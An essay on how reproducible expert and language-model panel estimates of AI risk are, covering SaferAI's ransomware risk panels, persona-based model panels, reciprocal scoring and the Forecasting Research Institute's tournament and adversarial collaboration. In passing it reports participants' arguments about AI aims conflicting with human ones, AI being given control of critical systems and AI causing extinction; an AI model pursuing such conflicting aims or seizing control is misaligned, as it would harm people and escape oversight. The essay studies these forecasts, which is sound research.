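| 2 hours 3 minutes | 10.0 pp | 9.0 pp |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 18.2 pp | 25.3 pp |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 32.5 pp | 33.7 pp |
| Average | 16.3 pp | 16.9 pp |

Discussion may have affected the estimates more than the similar averages suggest. Each group discussed one task before starting the next, so every first estimate after the easiest task may reflect earlier conversations. On the hardest task, for example, a member of group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think less about whether a puzzle was hard and more about whether it resembled a real network.

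Something similar may have happened in group A. On the fourth task, one member began at 40%, closer to group B's 32% and 35% than to the other two members' 55% and 60%. After the discussion, this expert moved to 55%, and then began the hardest task at 70%. We can't know what this expert would have said after an hour with group B.

Only the first estimates for the easiest task came before any discussion within the groups, and a single answer determines which group looks more worried at that point. Among the five people who completed every task, group A gave higher estimates (27%, 30% and 35%) than group B (25% and 25.5%). If we include the two people who left early, group B's average is higher, at 42% to group A's 30%, because one member of group B had said 75%. That person's estimate fell to 30% after the discussion. The easiest task is also a poor test, because an AI model that can solve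 only easy puzzles gives experts little reason to depart from the baseline.

The discussions made each group look more united. The range of answers among group A's three remaining members narrowed on every task, and group B's two members finished with identical answers on four of the five tasks. Someone who saw only group B's results would see both experts say 38% and would not know that a similar group had said 72%.

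The most plausible explanation combines these causes. The experts disagreed about how well benchmarks predict real attacks, the wording let them picture different situations, and discussion probably strengthened the more common view in each group. There were too few experts to work out how much each cause contributed. The organisers could have learned more, with little extra effort, by collecting first estimates for all five tasks before anyone discussed them.

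Both groups also started from the same 25% baseline and saw the tasks in order of increasing difficulty, so comparing their estimates would not reveal errors caused by the baseline or the order. Some participants said the order made them inclined to raise their estimates each time. Murray and colleagues describe group B's figures as a conservative lower bound. These figures are the lower of the two sets of estimates, but the true probabilities could be lower still.

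### Nine experts in one panel

In its next study, SaferAI did collect a complete set of private estimates before any discussion, but from only one panel. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 experts for *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, and nine agreed to take part. The experts estimated ten parts of a risk model for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, including the number of criminal groups, the attempts each group makes a year, the chance of success at each step and the cost to the victim.

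The experts estimated each part at five levels of AI capability, which meant 50 best guesses, each with a range and a level of confidence. They did this in two rounds. In between, they had an online discussion led by superforecasters, generalists who had been highly accurate in earlier short-range forecasting tournaments. According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the SaferAI team's account of the project, estimating this scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

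The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the imagined AI model became more capable, while disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly constant. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability can't go above 100%, whereas a number of attackers has no upper limit.

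In the pilot, by contrast, disagreement about a probability did grow, with final answers ranging from 25.5% to 30% on the easiest task and from 38% to 75% on the hardest. The two studies covered different steps of an attack and used different puzzles, so their results don't necessarily conflict. It may also matter that all nine experts in the later study took part in the same discussion. Most of the pilot's disagreement on the hardest task was between groups, and a study with one panel can't detect that.

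Some answers were odd. One expert gave an estimate a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same answer at all five levels of AI capability for one part of the model. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, so for some of them the width of the range was almost unrelated to their distance from the average.

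The experts again discussed the value of benchmarks. One of their sharpest disagreements was about whether an AI model that is good at coding would also help criminals negotiate a ransom. They also disagreed about what limits the number of attackers. Some thought better AI would let new groups enter the business. Others argued that lack of technical skill isn't the main barrier, because established gangs choose their partners carefully and one had demanded a deposit of one bitcoin.

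These disagreements compound because the risk model multiplies its parts. If one panel's figures for the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack were each twice another panel's, its estimate of annual damage would be 16 times as high.

### Do narrow questions hide disagreement?

SaferAI asked its experts narrow questions instead of asking directly for the total annual damage. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the team said that experts find narrow questions easier to think about and much easier to agree on. One commenter objected that ease of agreement is a bad reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and organisers who choose the model themselves hide that disagreement.

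The team replied that experts often interpret even very narrow questions differently. Experts who estimate total damage might be imagining quite different scenarios, and the organisers could not distinguish those differences from real disagreement about the risk.

Narrow questions should make panels more reproducible by reducing misunderstandings, but panels that use the same risk model also share its mistakes. SaferAI's model assumes, for example, that companies do not improve their defences as AI improves. If that assumption is badly wrong, every panel's total will be wrong in the same way. Asking each panel to estimate both the individual steps and the total would show whether its members accept the model. The SaferAI team said it would like to do this but had lacked the time and the money to pay experts.

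### Panels of language models

Murray and colleagues tried language models as estimators because qualified experts are scarce. In the ransomware study, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with descriptions of five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. Claude's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. When the risk model multiplied the estimates together, the increase in damage due to AI could be more than ten times as large with the human experts' estimates as with Claude's.

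*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reran three human studies using two models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Each panel had five personas, such as a malware analyst and a compliance officer, all run on the same model. The model produced a separate estimate and explanation for each persona. Acting as mediator, it then summarised these without attributing them to any persona, and produced revised estimates based on the summary. Lorenz and Fritz averaged the final estimates. Fritz also co-wrote the ransomware study, so this was not a fully independent check on SaferAI's work.

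On the five tasks from the pilot, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from human group A by 5.0 pp on average, and the Opus 4.1 panel differed from it by 12.8 pp. Both models were closer to group A than group B was, at 16.6 pp. This is limited evidence that language models can stand in for experts, because the result depends on which experts we compare them with. The GPT-5.1 panel must be at least 11.6 pp from group B, so its answers would have looked much less like expert judgment if SaferAI had convened only that group. No estimator can match both human groups when they disagree this much, and nobody knows which one it should match.

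The models differed most from the human experts on the third task. They put the criminals' chance of success at 51% to 61%, while the human answers ranged from about 30% to 39%. Human experts noticed that the puzzle's long solving time overstated its technical difficulty. Lorenz and Fritz suggest this may explain the models' higher estimates.

The models did better on a test with known answers. Lorenz and Fritz hid the AI agents' overall Cybench scores one at a time and had the panels estimate each hidden score from the other agents' scores and descriptions. The average error was 4.5 percentage points (pp) for GPT-5.1 and 4.9 pp for Opus 4.1. Without that information, the errors rose to 18.9 pp and 13.4 pp, so the models were not simply recalling published results. This is good evidence that they can use a briefing sensibly. But estimating one benchmark score from others is much easier than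 estimating what a benchmark score means for crime, which is the question that divided the human groups.

### Why a thousand reruns are not a thousand opinions

Rerunning the ransomware study with GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost about $11. An organiser could run around 900 GPT-5.1 panels for the price of SaferAI's human panel. The model panels would probably agree closely, but their agreement would mean much less than agreement between human panels.

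The estimates depended more on the model than on the persona. On the ransomware study's questions, first-round estimates differed by an average of 2.4 pp between personas on the same model and 4.8 pp between models using the same persona. After mediation, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 pp, but the difference between models was still 4.4 pp. An analyst who calculated a standard error from the five final estimates would typically get about 0.2 pp, even though switching to another company's model changes the answer by far more.

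The choice of personas also made little difference to the estimates on the pilot questions. When Lorenz and Fritz replaced the five security specialist personas with five identical superforecasters, the average estimates changed by 3.0 percentage points for GPT-5.1 and 1.9 for Opus 4.1. Human experts bring different experience to a panel, but all the personas draw on what one model learned in training, and describing a malware analyst to the model does not give it an analyst's experience.

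Any mistake a model learned in training is therefore likely to recur in every persona and every rerun. If the errors had a correlation of 0.9 between reruns, the formula for dependent experts would make a thousand reruns equivalent to 1.1 independent experts. The true correlation is unknown and surely varies with the question, but it would have to be very low for hundreds of reruns to add much independent information.

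Repeating a panel with one model is more like asking the same expert the same question again, with the advantage that a model started afresh has no record of its earlier answer. The repetition shows whether the estimates are consistent or depend heavily on the randomness in how the model generates text. Inconsistent estimates would be of little use, but consistent ones can still be wrong, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

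Using models from two companies is a better test, though both were probably trained on much of the same public text. In the ransomware study, the two models' estimates differed most on quantities, as the human experts' did. The table shows their final median estimates for the most capable imagined AI model.

| | Baseline without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
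| Attempts per group each year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 8,400 attempted attacks a year for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Opus 4.1, nearly 19 times as many. The models' explanations did not indicate this difference, since both panels cited limits such as law enforcement and a saturated market in every second-round explanation for these two questions.

Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the spread of a panel's final answers understates the uncertainty. They recommend looking at the spread in the first round and at the disagreement between models.

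### Ice sheets again

Agreement between two models can also mislead an organiser who has no human answers to compare with theirs. Lorenz and Fritz reran the 2019 ice-sheet elicitation with language models and compared the results with usable answers from 14 of the original human experts. For 2050 under strong warming, the GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 panels both gave a median of about 65 mm of sea-level rise from melting ice. The human median was nearly twice as high, at 120 mm.

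For 2300, the models no longer agreed with each other either. GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human figure, while Opus 4.1's was closer to the experts' and 2.6 times GPT-5.1's. Both models' training data extends past the publication of the human study, so they may have learned from its results, but they clearly did not just repeat them.

The original pair of ice-sheet studies could not separate the effects of new evidence from those of new experts. Reruns with a language model might, because an organiser can keep the panel the same and change only the briefing. When Lorenz and Fritz added post-2018 observations of the ice sheets, the medians from GPT-5.1 fell by 11% to 28%. The median for 2300 under strong warming fell from 1,178 to 941 mm.

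However, GPT-5.1's training data ran until September 2024, so the model had probably already learned from much of the later research. The comparison therefore measured the effect of putting certain observations in the briefing, which may be quite different from the effect of learning about them for the first time. It is also unclear whether the forecast for 2300 should have fallen by as much as 237 mm, and Lorenz and Fritz do not claim that this was the right amount. The added observations differed from the earlier trend by only 0.1 or 0.2 mm for each ice sheet, less than their margins of error. Data this close to the trend are some evidence against rapid acceleration, but they cover only a few years.

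### The ransom question

Reruns were more useful for finding a fault in a question. According to the worksheet for the ransomware study, 30% of victims pay a ransom, which averages $550,000. The question asked for the mean ransom across all successful attacks. If we include the victims who pay nothing, that mean is 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. The human panel instead estimated the average among victims who pay, which is what the organisers had intended.

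In each of the language-model panels, four of the five personas started from $165,000. At the lowest level of AI capability, the first-round median was $180,000 for GPT-5.1 and $550,000 for the human experts. Most of this gap arose because the personas and the experts read one sentence differently, not because they disagreed about how much money criminals could extract. The personas' reading fits the literal wording, so it was not simply a mistake.

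Lorenz and Fritz found the source of the problem in the models' reasoning traces, the working text a model produces before its answer. For Opus 4.1, the calculation did not appear in the written explanations that accompanied the estimates. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the question and specified the average among victims who pay, all ten personas began within 6% of $550,000. The median from GPT-5.1 then stayed within 6% of the human median at every level of AI capability. The median from Opus 4.1 still rose to 1.7 times the human figure at the highest level, so clearer wording did not remove all the disagreement.

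Mediation made the confusion worse in the Opus 4.1 panel. One persona had interpreted the question as the human experts did and estimated $575,000. After the mediator's summary described this estimate as notably higher than the rest, the persona lowered it to $275,000, explaining that an outlier should moderate its answer. In the GPT-5.1 panel, the persona in the same position kept its estimate and correctly suggested that the others were mixing the size of a ransom with the chance of payment. Human experts can make the same mistake as the Opus 4.1 panel if they see each other's numbers without discussing what the numbers measure.

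This suggests that, before recruiting anyone, an organiser could give the draft briefing to several language models and read how they interpret each question. Doing this before the pilot might have shown, for a few dollars, that the briefing should specify whether the imagined AI model could solve a puzzle every time or only once. The organiser would still need at least two groups of people to find out whether experts agree about the answer.

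## A tournament between AI experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, asked AI experts and superforecasters the same questions about AI catastrophe and gave them four months to persuade each other. At the end, the experts' median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups used the same definitions and procedure but came from different pools, so comparing them was not a replication. The organisers also divided each group into teams, and comparing teams of the same kind would be much closer to a replication.

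### Who took part and what they did

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it covered nuclear weapons, biological risks and AI, along with dozens of shorter-range questions. In an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), the institute's research director says that earlier estimates of "AI risk" could refer to anything from annoyance to extinction, so his team spent about six months writing definitions. They defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

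The tournament's 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, 32 of whom specialised in AI. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, swaps the two totals, but the table in the same post shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. Next, they worked in teams that mixed the two groups. In the last stage, they could read another team's forecasts and reasoning and revise their own. Each team wrote a summary of its members' main arguments, and the organisers gave prizes for good explanations as well as for accuracy. The organisers could score the short-range forecasts against events, but needed another method for forecasts about 2050 or 2100.

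### Paying people to predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed paying forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. The organisers recruit people with good track records and divide them into two groups that have no contact. Everyone answers the same question, and the organisers pay each forecaster according to how close the answer is to the other group's median, so they can score answers without knowing the true one. If that median is 4%, someone who answered 5% has a squared error of 1, and someone who answered 10% has a squared error of 36.

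This can encourage honesty because a forecaster who thinks the other group is well informed and trying hard should expect its answer to be near the truth. The best way to predict it is then to work out the truth. In the paper's model, a forecaster who reports f gets a benefit of

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − m)² − cost of effort

where θ is the truth, m is the others' average, α is how much the forecaster cares about the truth, and π is the size of the prize. The best report is a weighted average:

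f = (α × own estimate of θ + π × own estimate of m) / (α + π)

A forecaster who expects the others to be unbiased has the same estimate for θ and m, and so reports that estimate. Forecasters who think the others are wrong have a reason to report something other than their own estimate. Suppose someone believes the risk is 2%, expects the others to average 10%, and gives the prize three times as much weight as the truth. Their best report is then 8%. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody should expect a biased answer from people with strong records. That is reasonable for superforecasters predicting other superforecasters, but much less so when two groups regard each other as mistaken.

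Forecasters could also settle on a lazy answer. In the paper's example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. If all three answer zero without doing any work, all three win, and none can gain by changing only their own answer. The same is true if they all copy a figure from a quick search. One forecaster who always does the work can break this pattern if the others know such a person is taking part.

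Private knowledge creates a similar problem, because forecasters have an incentive to ignore a useful article that the other group has probably missed. The proposed remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. For a team of twelve, it is 28%.

A randomised experiment gave reciprocal scoring some support. Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 members of the public ten questions on topics such as the weather and oil prices, all with answers due within the month. On the main measure of accuracy, people who expected reciprocal scoring did as well as people who expected to be scored against the outcome, and both groups did better than people who had no reward for accuracy. On a second measure, which used each person's whole range of estimates, the reciprocal scoring group did slightly worse than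 the group scored against the outcome.

However, participants in the reciprocal condition were trying to match a panel of superforecasters who were competing to predict the real outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this is closer to a different method, in which organisers score people against a trusted proxy for the truth. Nobody in the tournament could expect a payment based on the real outcome in 2100, so the experiment did not test the hardest part of the idea.

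The same 2021 paper includes a test that looks more like parallel panels. Two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how 13 American policies would affect deaths from COVID-19, without any contact between the teams. Their rankings for deaths in 2020 were strongly correlated, at 0.83, but each forecaster earned more by matching the other team, so some of the agreement may have come from the payment. In a survey afterwards, seven of the 19 who replied said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, although the difference was only about 15% on average.

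The forecasters also shared a large error. Their combined median for American deaths without new policies was 280,000 in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. Actual deaths were almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in 2021 by late September alone. The high correlation between the teams did not reveal this error, though the error does not discredit the ranking of the policies.

The tournament used a different version of reciprocal scoring. For each long-range question, participants gave their own forecast and separately predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. Their reciprocal score depended on those predictions, so a worried expert could report a 20% risk and score well by correctly predicting that superforecasters would say 0.4%. This removed most of the pressure to conform, but also the direct reward for an accurate forecast of one's own.

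### What the two groups answered

The table shows the median forecasts that Hadshar reports for AI.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | 0.34 pp | 35 |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | 4.3 pp | 6.8 |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 pp | 5.6 |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 pp | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.1 pp | 37 |
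| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 pp | 7.9 |

The gap between the two groups' answers grows in percentage points as the date gets later, but the ratio between them falls. The ratios for 2030 are very large mainly because the superforecasters' figures are so close to zero. Karger says in the interview that nobody knows how to elicit such low probabilities well, and that most research on forecasting has used questions whose true answers lie between 20% and 80%.

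Readers may also see figures of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. These are estimates of the risk of extinction from all causes by 2100, although Karger gives them as the figures for AI at one point in the interview.

The superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 18% of their median estimate for catastrophe, and the experts' was 25%. Ratios of medians are only a rough guide, but the two groups seem to have had similar views on how likely an AI catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone. They disagreed much more about whether a catastrophe would happen.

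The teams argued about both steps. Those who doubted that AI could cause extinction argued that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to kill them. Others replied that an AI might need to succeed only once. On the earlier step, participants disagreed about whether advanced AI would arrive in time, whether its aims would conflict with human ones, and whether people would give it control of critical systems because it was so efficient.

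The groups agreed more about what to do. Both gave AI the largest share when dividing an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. The superforecasters did this even though they thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100. But when the organisers asked how to divide $50 billion in a world spending nothing on these risks, the superforecasters' final answers put nuclear risk first and AI second. The rival earthquake studies had also roughly agreed on the ranking of sites.

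### The spread inside each group

The difference between the two groups was smaller than some of the differences within them. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) divides each group into fifths by how well people predicted others' forecasts. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put the risk of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%, about the same as the typical expert's estimate. Among experts, the best fifth put it at 1.1% and the worst fifth at 32%.

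On extinction from AI, the participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts were much closer together. The median was 0.088% among the top 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among the top five AI experts, which reduces the ratio between the two groups' medians from 7.9 to 2.7. This may suggest that people who understand both sides end up with low estimates. Hadshar notes that the low figures would deserve more weight if skill at predicting others goes with long-range accuracy, but nobody knows yet whether it does.

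The pattern has other explanations. Superforecasters were better than experts only at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar suggests this may be because they are a small community who often discuss forecasts with each other. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. A superforecaster who put the risk at 0.4% and made this assumption would predict the superforecasters' median almost perfectly without understanding anyone's arguments, while one who said 20% would be far off. This assumption could explain only part of the pattern, because the top superforecasters' median was well below their group's median.

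The medians also depended on who answered. A survey after the tournament compared answers from 78 of the superforecasters and 21 of the AI experts. Among these people, the median tournament forecast for extinction from AI was 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for experts. Leaving out about ten superforecasters lowered their median by two fifths, from 0.38%, so that figure is less precise than it looks. The eightfold gap between the groups hardly changed.

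How the question is asked may matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. The odds version also gave examples of very unlikely events, so the format may not have caused the whole difference. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be weaker for the tournament's experts, who had mostly thought about these risks before, and for superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but the organisers did not test both formats in the tournament. If even a small part of the effect carried over, two panels using different answer formats could disagree more than the experts and superforecasters did.

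### Why so few people changed their minds

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the journal article on the tournament, reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants exchanged thousands of forecasts and millions of words. Ideal reasoners with the same prior would have converged, so the participants must have had different priors or reasoned imperfectly.

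The organisers may have recruited unusually worried experts. They advertised through blogs and social media, and *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a notice on a forum for effective altruists, asked people interested in taking part to answer questions about their views on existential risk. Effective altruism is a movement that gives a lot of attention to such risks. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

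People who think a risk is small are less likely to spend their careers on it, so these figures suggest that the experts were more worried than AI researchers in general. Karger notes that their estimates were roughly in line with earlier expert estimates, but the earlier studies may have had the same selection problem. The institute could check by comparing the AI experts who had attended meetups with those who had not, although the result would be rough with only about 30 people. Selection can explain why the two groups started far apart, but not why they remained far apart.

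Superforecasters' lower estimates may partly reflect an expectation that AI will develop more slowly, but a gap remained when both groups assumed the same date. The survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or an equally profound change, had arrived by 2070. The median probability of extinction by 2100 was then 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts, so the ratio fell only from 9 to 6. When participants instead assumed a year in which the world economy exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%, the medians were 1% and 3%.

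Beliefs about timing therefore seem to explain some of the disagreement, but the survey question asked for the probability of human extinction without saying that AI had to be the cause. Hadshar compares the answers with forecasts of extinction from AI and finds that the superforecasters' estimate more than quadrupled, to 1%. But 1% was also their median for extinction from all causes in the main tournament. If they read the question literally, the assumption of artificial general intelligence may not have raised their estimate at all.

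Some of the differences in assumptions probably had little to do with AI. Karger says that participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated, which may reflect how fragile they think the world is. Someone who believes that governments usually respond to danger in time will give low estimates for both AI and pandemics. An argument about AI capabilities would do little to change that belief.

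The incentives gave participants little reason to change their forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving judgments of existential risk* that predicting other people's judgments could make forecasters more accountable on topics that nobody can score objectively. But a participant could collect the reward for predicting the superforecasters' median while believing the superforecasters were completely wrong. Both sides had the same incentives, so weak incentives can't explain which side gave higher forecasts.

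Some participants complained about the discussions. One wrote that experts and superforecasters began to exchange views only after months of work, when people were tired. Forum posts were also not required at this stage, the participant noted, as they had been in the first team stage. Another thought comment threads were a poor way to discuss such complicated questions and would have liked calls. About 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. If the experts who left were the least committed to their views, those who remained would have been harder to persuade.

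Some participants' qualifications were also in doubt. One person who had found the tournament through a blog said the organisers accepted them despite their having no relevant expertise, and another believed they had been wrongly counted as a superforecaster. A few such errors would not produce an eightfold gap between medians, but they could make the discussions worse.

Poor engagement probably explains only part of why the two groups did not converge. The participant who complained of fatigue thought other causes mattered more, including biases on both sides and loyalty to one's own team. A later study with more intensive discussion also produced little convergence, so a better forum probably would not have closed the gap.

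Karger and colleagues offer a further explanation in the journal article. They suggest that participants reasoned within ordinary human limits and looked for evidence that supported what they already believed. This is easier when a forecast is about 2100, because nobody will be around to hold the forecaster to account if it is wrong. In support, they found that the people most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was about AI in the long run.

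Other accounts also fit the evidence. Someone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous only after several decades of progress would give ordinary short-range forecasts and alarming long-range ones. A person who overestimates how worried others are is not necessarily wrong about AI. The superforecasters did not change their views much either. If people relax their standards when nobody can check them, that should apply to confident reassurance as much as to confident alarm.

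### The comparison between teams

The second stage of the tournament came close to using parallel panels. Several teams of superforecasters and several teams of experts discussed the same questions, using the same definitions. Nobody has published a comparison between teams of the same kind, which would show how much a team's answer depended on who was in it.

The Forecasting Research Institute has released most of the necessary data. According to its *xpt-lib*, the files contain each participant's forecasts under an anonymous code, with the stage and date, and give each expert's specialty. The description does not mention team membership, so an analyst would probably need to get that list from the institute.

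The analyst could then calculate each team's average log-odds from the private first-stage forecasts and again after the team discussions. Randomly regrouping the first-stage forecasts into teams of the same size, thousands of times, would show how far apart teams should be by chance. If the real teams were no further apart than this at first but much further apart after talking, the discussions must have created panel effects. The analyst would need to analyze superforecasters and experts separately and check whether dropouts had changed the teams.

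As a hypothetical example, if the log-odds of individual superforecasters have a standard deviation of 2, the averages of two randomly selected teams of ten will typically differ by 0.9 through chance alone. For small probabilities, one team's answer would then be about 2.4 times the other's. If discussion also shifts each team's average by an amount with a standard deviation of 1, the typical ratio rises to more than 5. Two teams of superforecasters could then disagree almost as much as the superforecasters and the experts did in the tournament as a whole.

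Team effects would also make the published error bars too narrow. For extinction from all causes by 2100, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval around the superforecasters' median is only about twice the lower end. One reader found this surprisingly precise, and another replied, correctly, that the interval describes uncertainty about the group's median and leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty. But an interval that treats participants as independent also leaves out any influence team members had on each other.

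The Unjournal (2024), which publishes open evaluations of research, released two reviews of the working paper, in July and August. The reviewers suggested further statistical measures and more formal inference, among other changes. The Unjournal later used an AI model to compare the working paper with the journal version, and the model's output indicated that the revision had not taken up these suggestions. The Unjournal noted that the model might be wrong or the changes might not have been needed, and invited the researchers to respond.

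### Two populations and two samples

If one team of superforecasters estimated 0.2% and another estimated 2%, the gap would come from who was on each team and how their discussions went. Averaging the estimates of more teams would reduce the influence of both.

The gap between superforecasters and AI experts is different, because adding more teams of each kind would measure it more precisely but would not make it go away. If the institute repeated the tournament with new people and again got 0.38% from superforecasters and 3% from AI experts, the procedure would be highly reproducible, and the disagreement would be just as large.

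Keith's objection to averaging rival views on climate change also applies to combining everyone's answers here. About three times as many superforecasters as AI experts answered the extinction question, so the median of the whole group would be much closer to the superforecasters' figure simply because the organisers had recruited more of them.

The tournament's short-range questions have so far given no reason to trust one group more than the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found the two groups about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had been resolved by then. AI experts know more about the technology, but they may have chosen their field because they were already worried about AI. Superforecasters have good records on questions about the next few years, but those records may be weak evidence of how well they judge an unprecedented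 event decades away.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should not rely on such estimates, especially to justify policies that impose large costs on particular people. It accepts that forecasting may be useful for research or private decisions. Karger answers that policymakers already rely on forecasts without stating them, and that publishing the numbers at least lets people see where they disagree.

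Both points matter when a rule depends on a threshold. If a government requires a safeguard whenever the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is above 0.1%, both groups' medians are high enough to require it. If the threshold is 1%, only the experts' median is. A government that consulted only one group could convene a second panel of the same kind, get the same answer, and never find out that the other group's forecast would have led to the opposite decision.

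## An adversarial collaboration on the causes of disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree settle in advance which questions to study and which answers would count against each side. A neutral moderator often runs the exchange and checks that each side can describe the other's view fairly. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that rival schools of forecasters use the method to negotiate bets, staking their reputations.

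Adversarial collaborations rarely convert anyone outright. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of participating scholars, about 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Opponents may also agree only on tests that matter little to either side. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* describes this danger in consciousness research, where looking for experiments about which every theory makes a prediction can lead to peripheral ones.

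The Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration on AI in April and May 2023. Some readers had blamed the lack of convergence in its earlier tournament on shallow discussion, so this time the institute recruited fewer people and asked each to do more. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results, and *Risk Analysis* published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in 2025.

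### Twenty-two people chosen because they disagreed

The institute recruited eleven "skeptics" from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. All had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% and had explained their forecasts well. The institute also recruited eleven "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the risk above 10%. They were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject. The search for them began with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project.

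The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below 1 million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics read *Most Important Century*, Holden Karnofsky's essay series on why AI may transform the world soon, and most attended three question sessions with AI risk experts. Both groups debated on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these calls.

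The skeptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's went from 25% to 20%. By the end, the highest estimate among the skeptics was 2% and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4%, so the two ranges almost overlapped, but the medians still differed by a factor of about 170.

The skeptics had little to do with even the small shift in the concerned group's estimates. Six of the group's members lowered their estimates, three of them citing how governments or the public were responding to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to react. One skeptic doubled an estimate only because most other people's were higher.

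Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. In a final survey, each group listed the best arguments on both sides, and its account of the other side's case largely matched that side's own. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because people can list an argument without appreciating its force, and some participants complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

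### What a crux is worth

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of them events that would or wouldn't happen by 2030. To compare the best ones, the institute asked each participant for the probability of the event, P(C), and for the probability of catastrophe if it happened, P(U|C). It already had their overall estimate of catastrophe, P(U). The probability of catastrophe if the event doesn't happen, P(U|not C), then follows from

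P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

Suppose someone puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. They think there is a 25% chance that AI will fail some safety test by 2030, and they would raise their estimate to 50% if it did. If it doesn't fail, their estimate must fall to 10%, because a quarter of 50% plus three quarters of 10% is 20%. They therefore expect a 25% chance of moving up by 30 percentage points and a 75% chance of moving down by 10. The average change is zero, but the average size of the change is 15 points.

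Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic version of this idea, which they call the value of information:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

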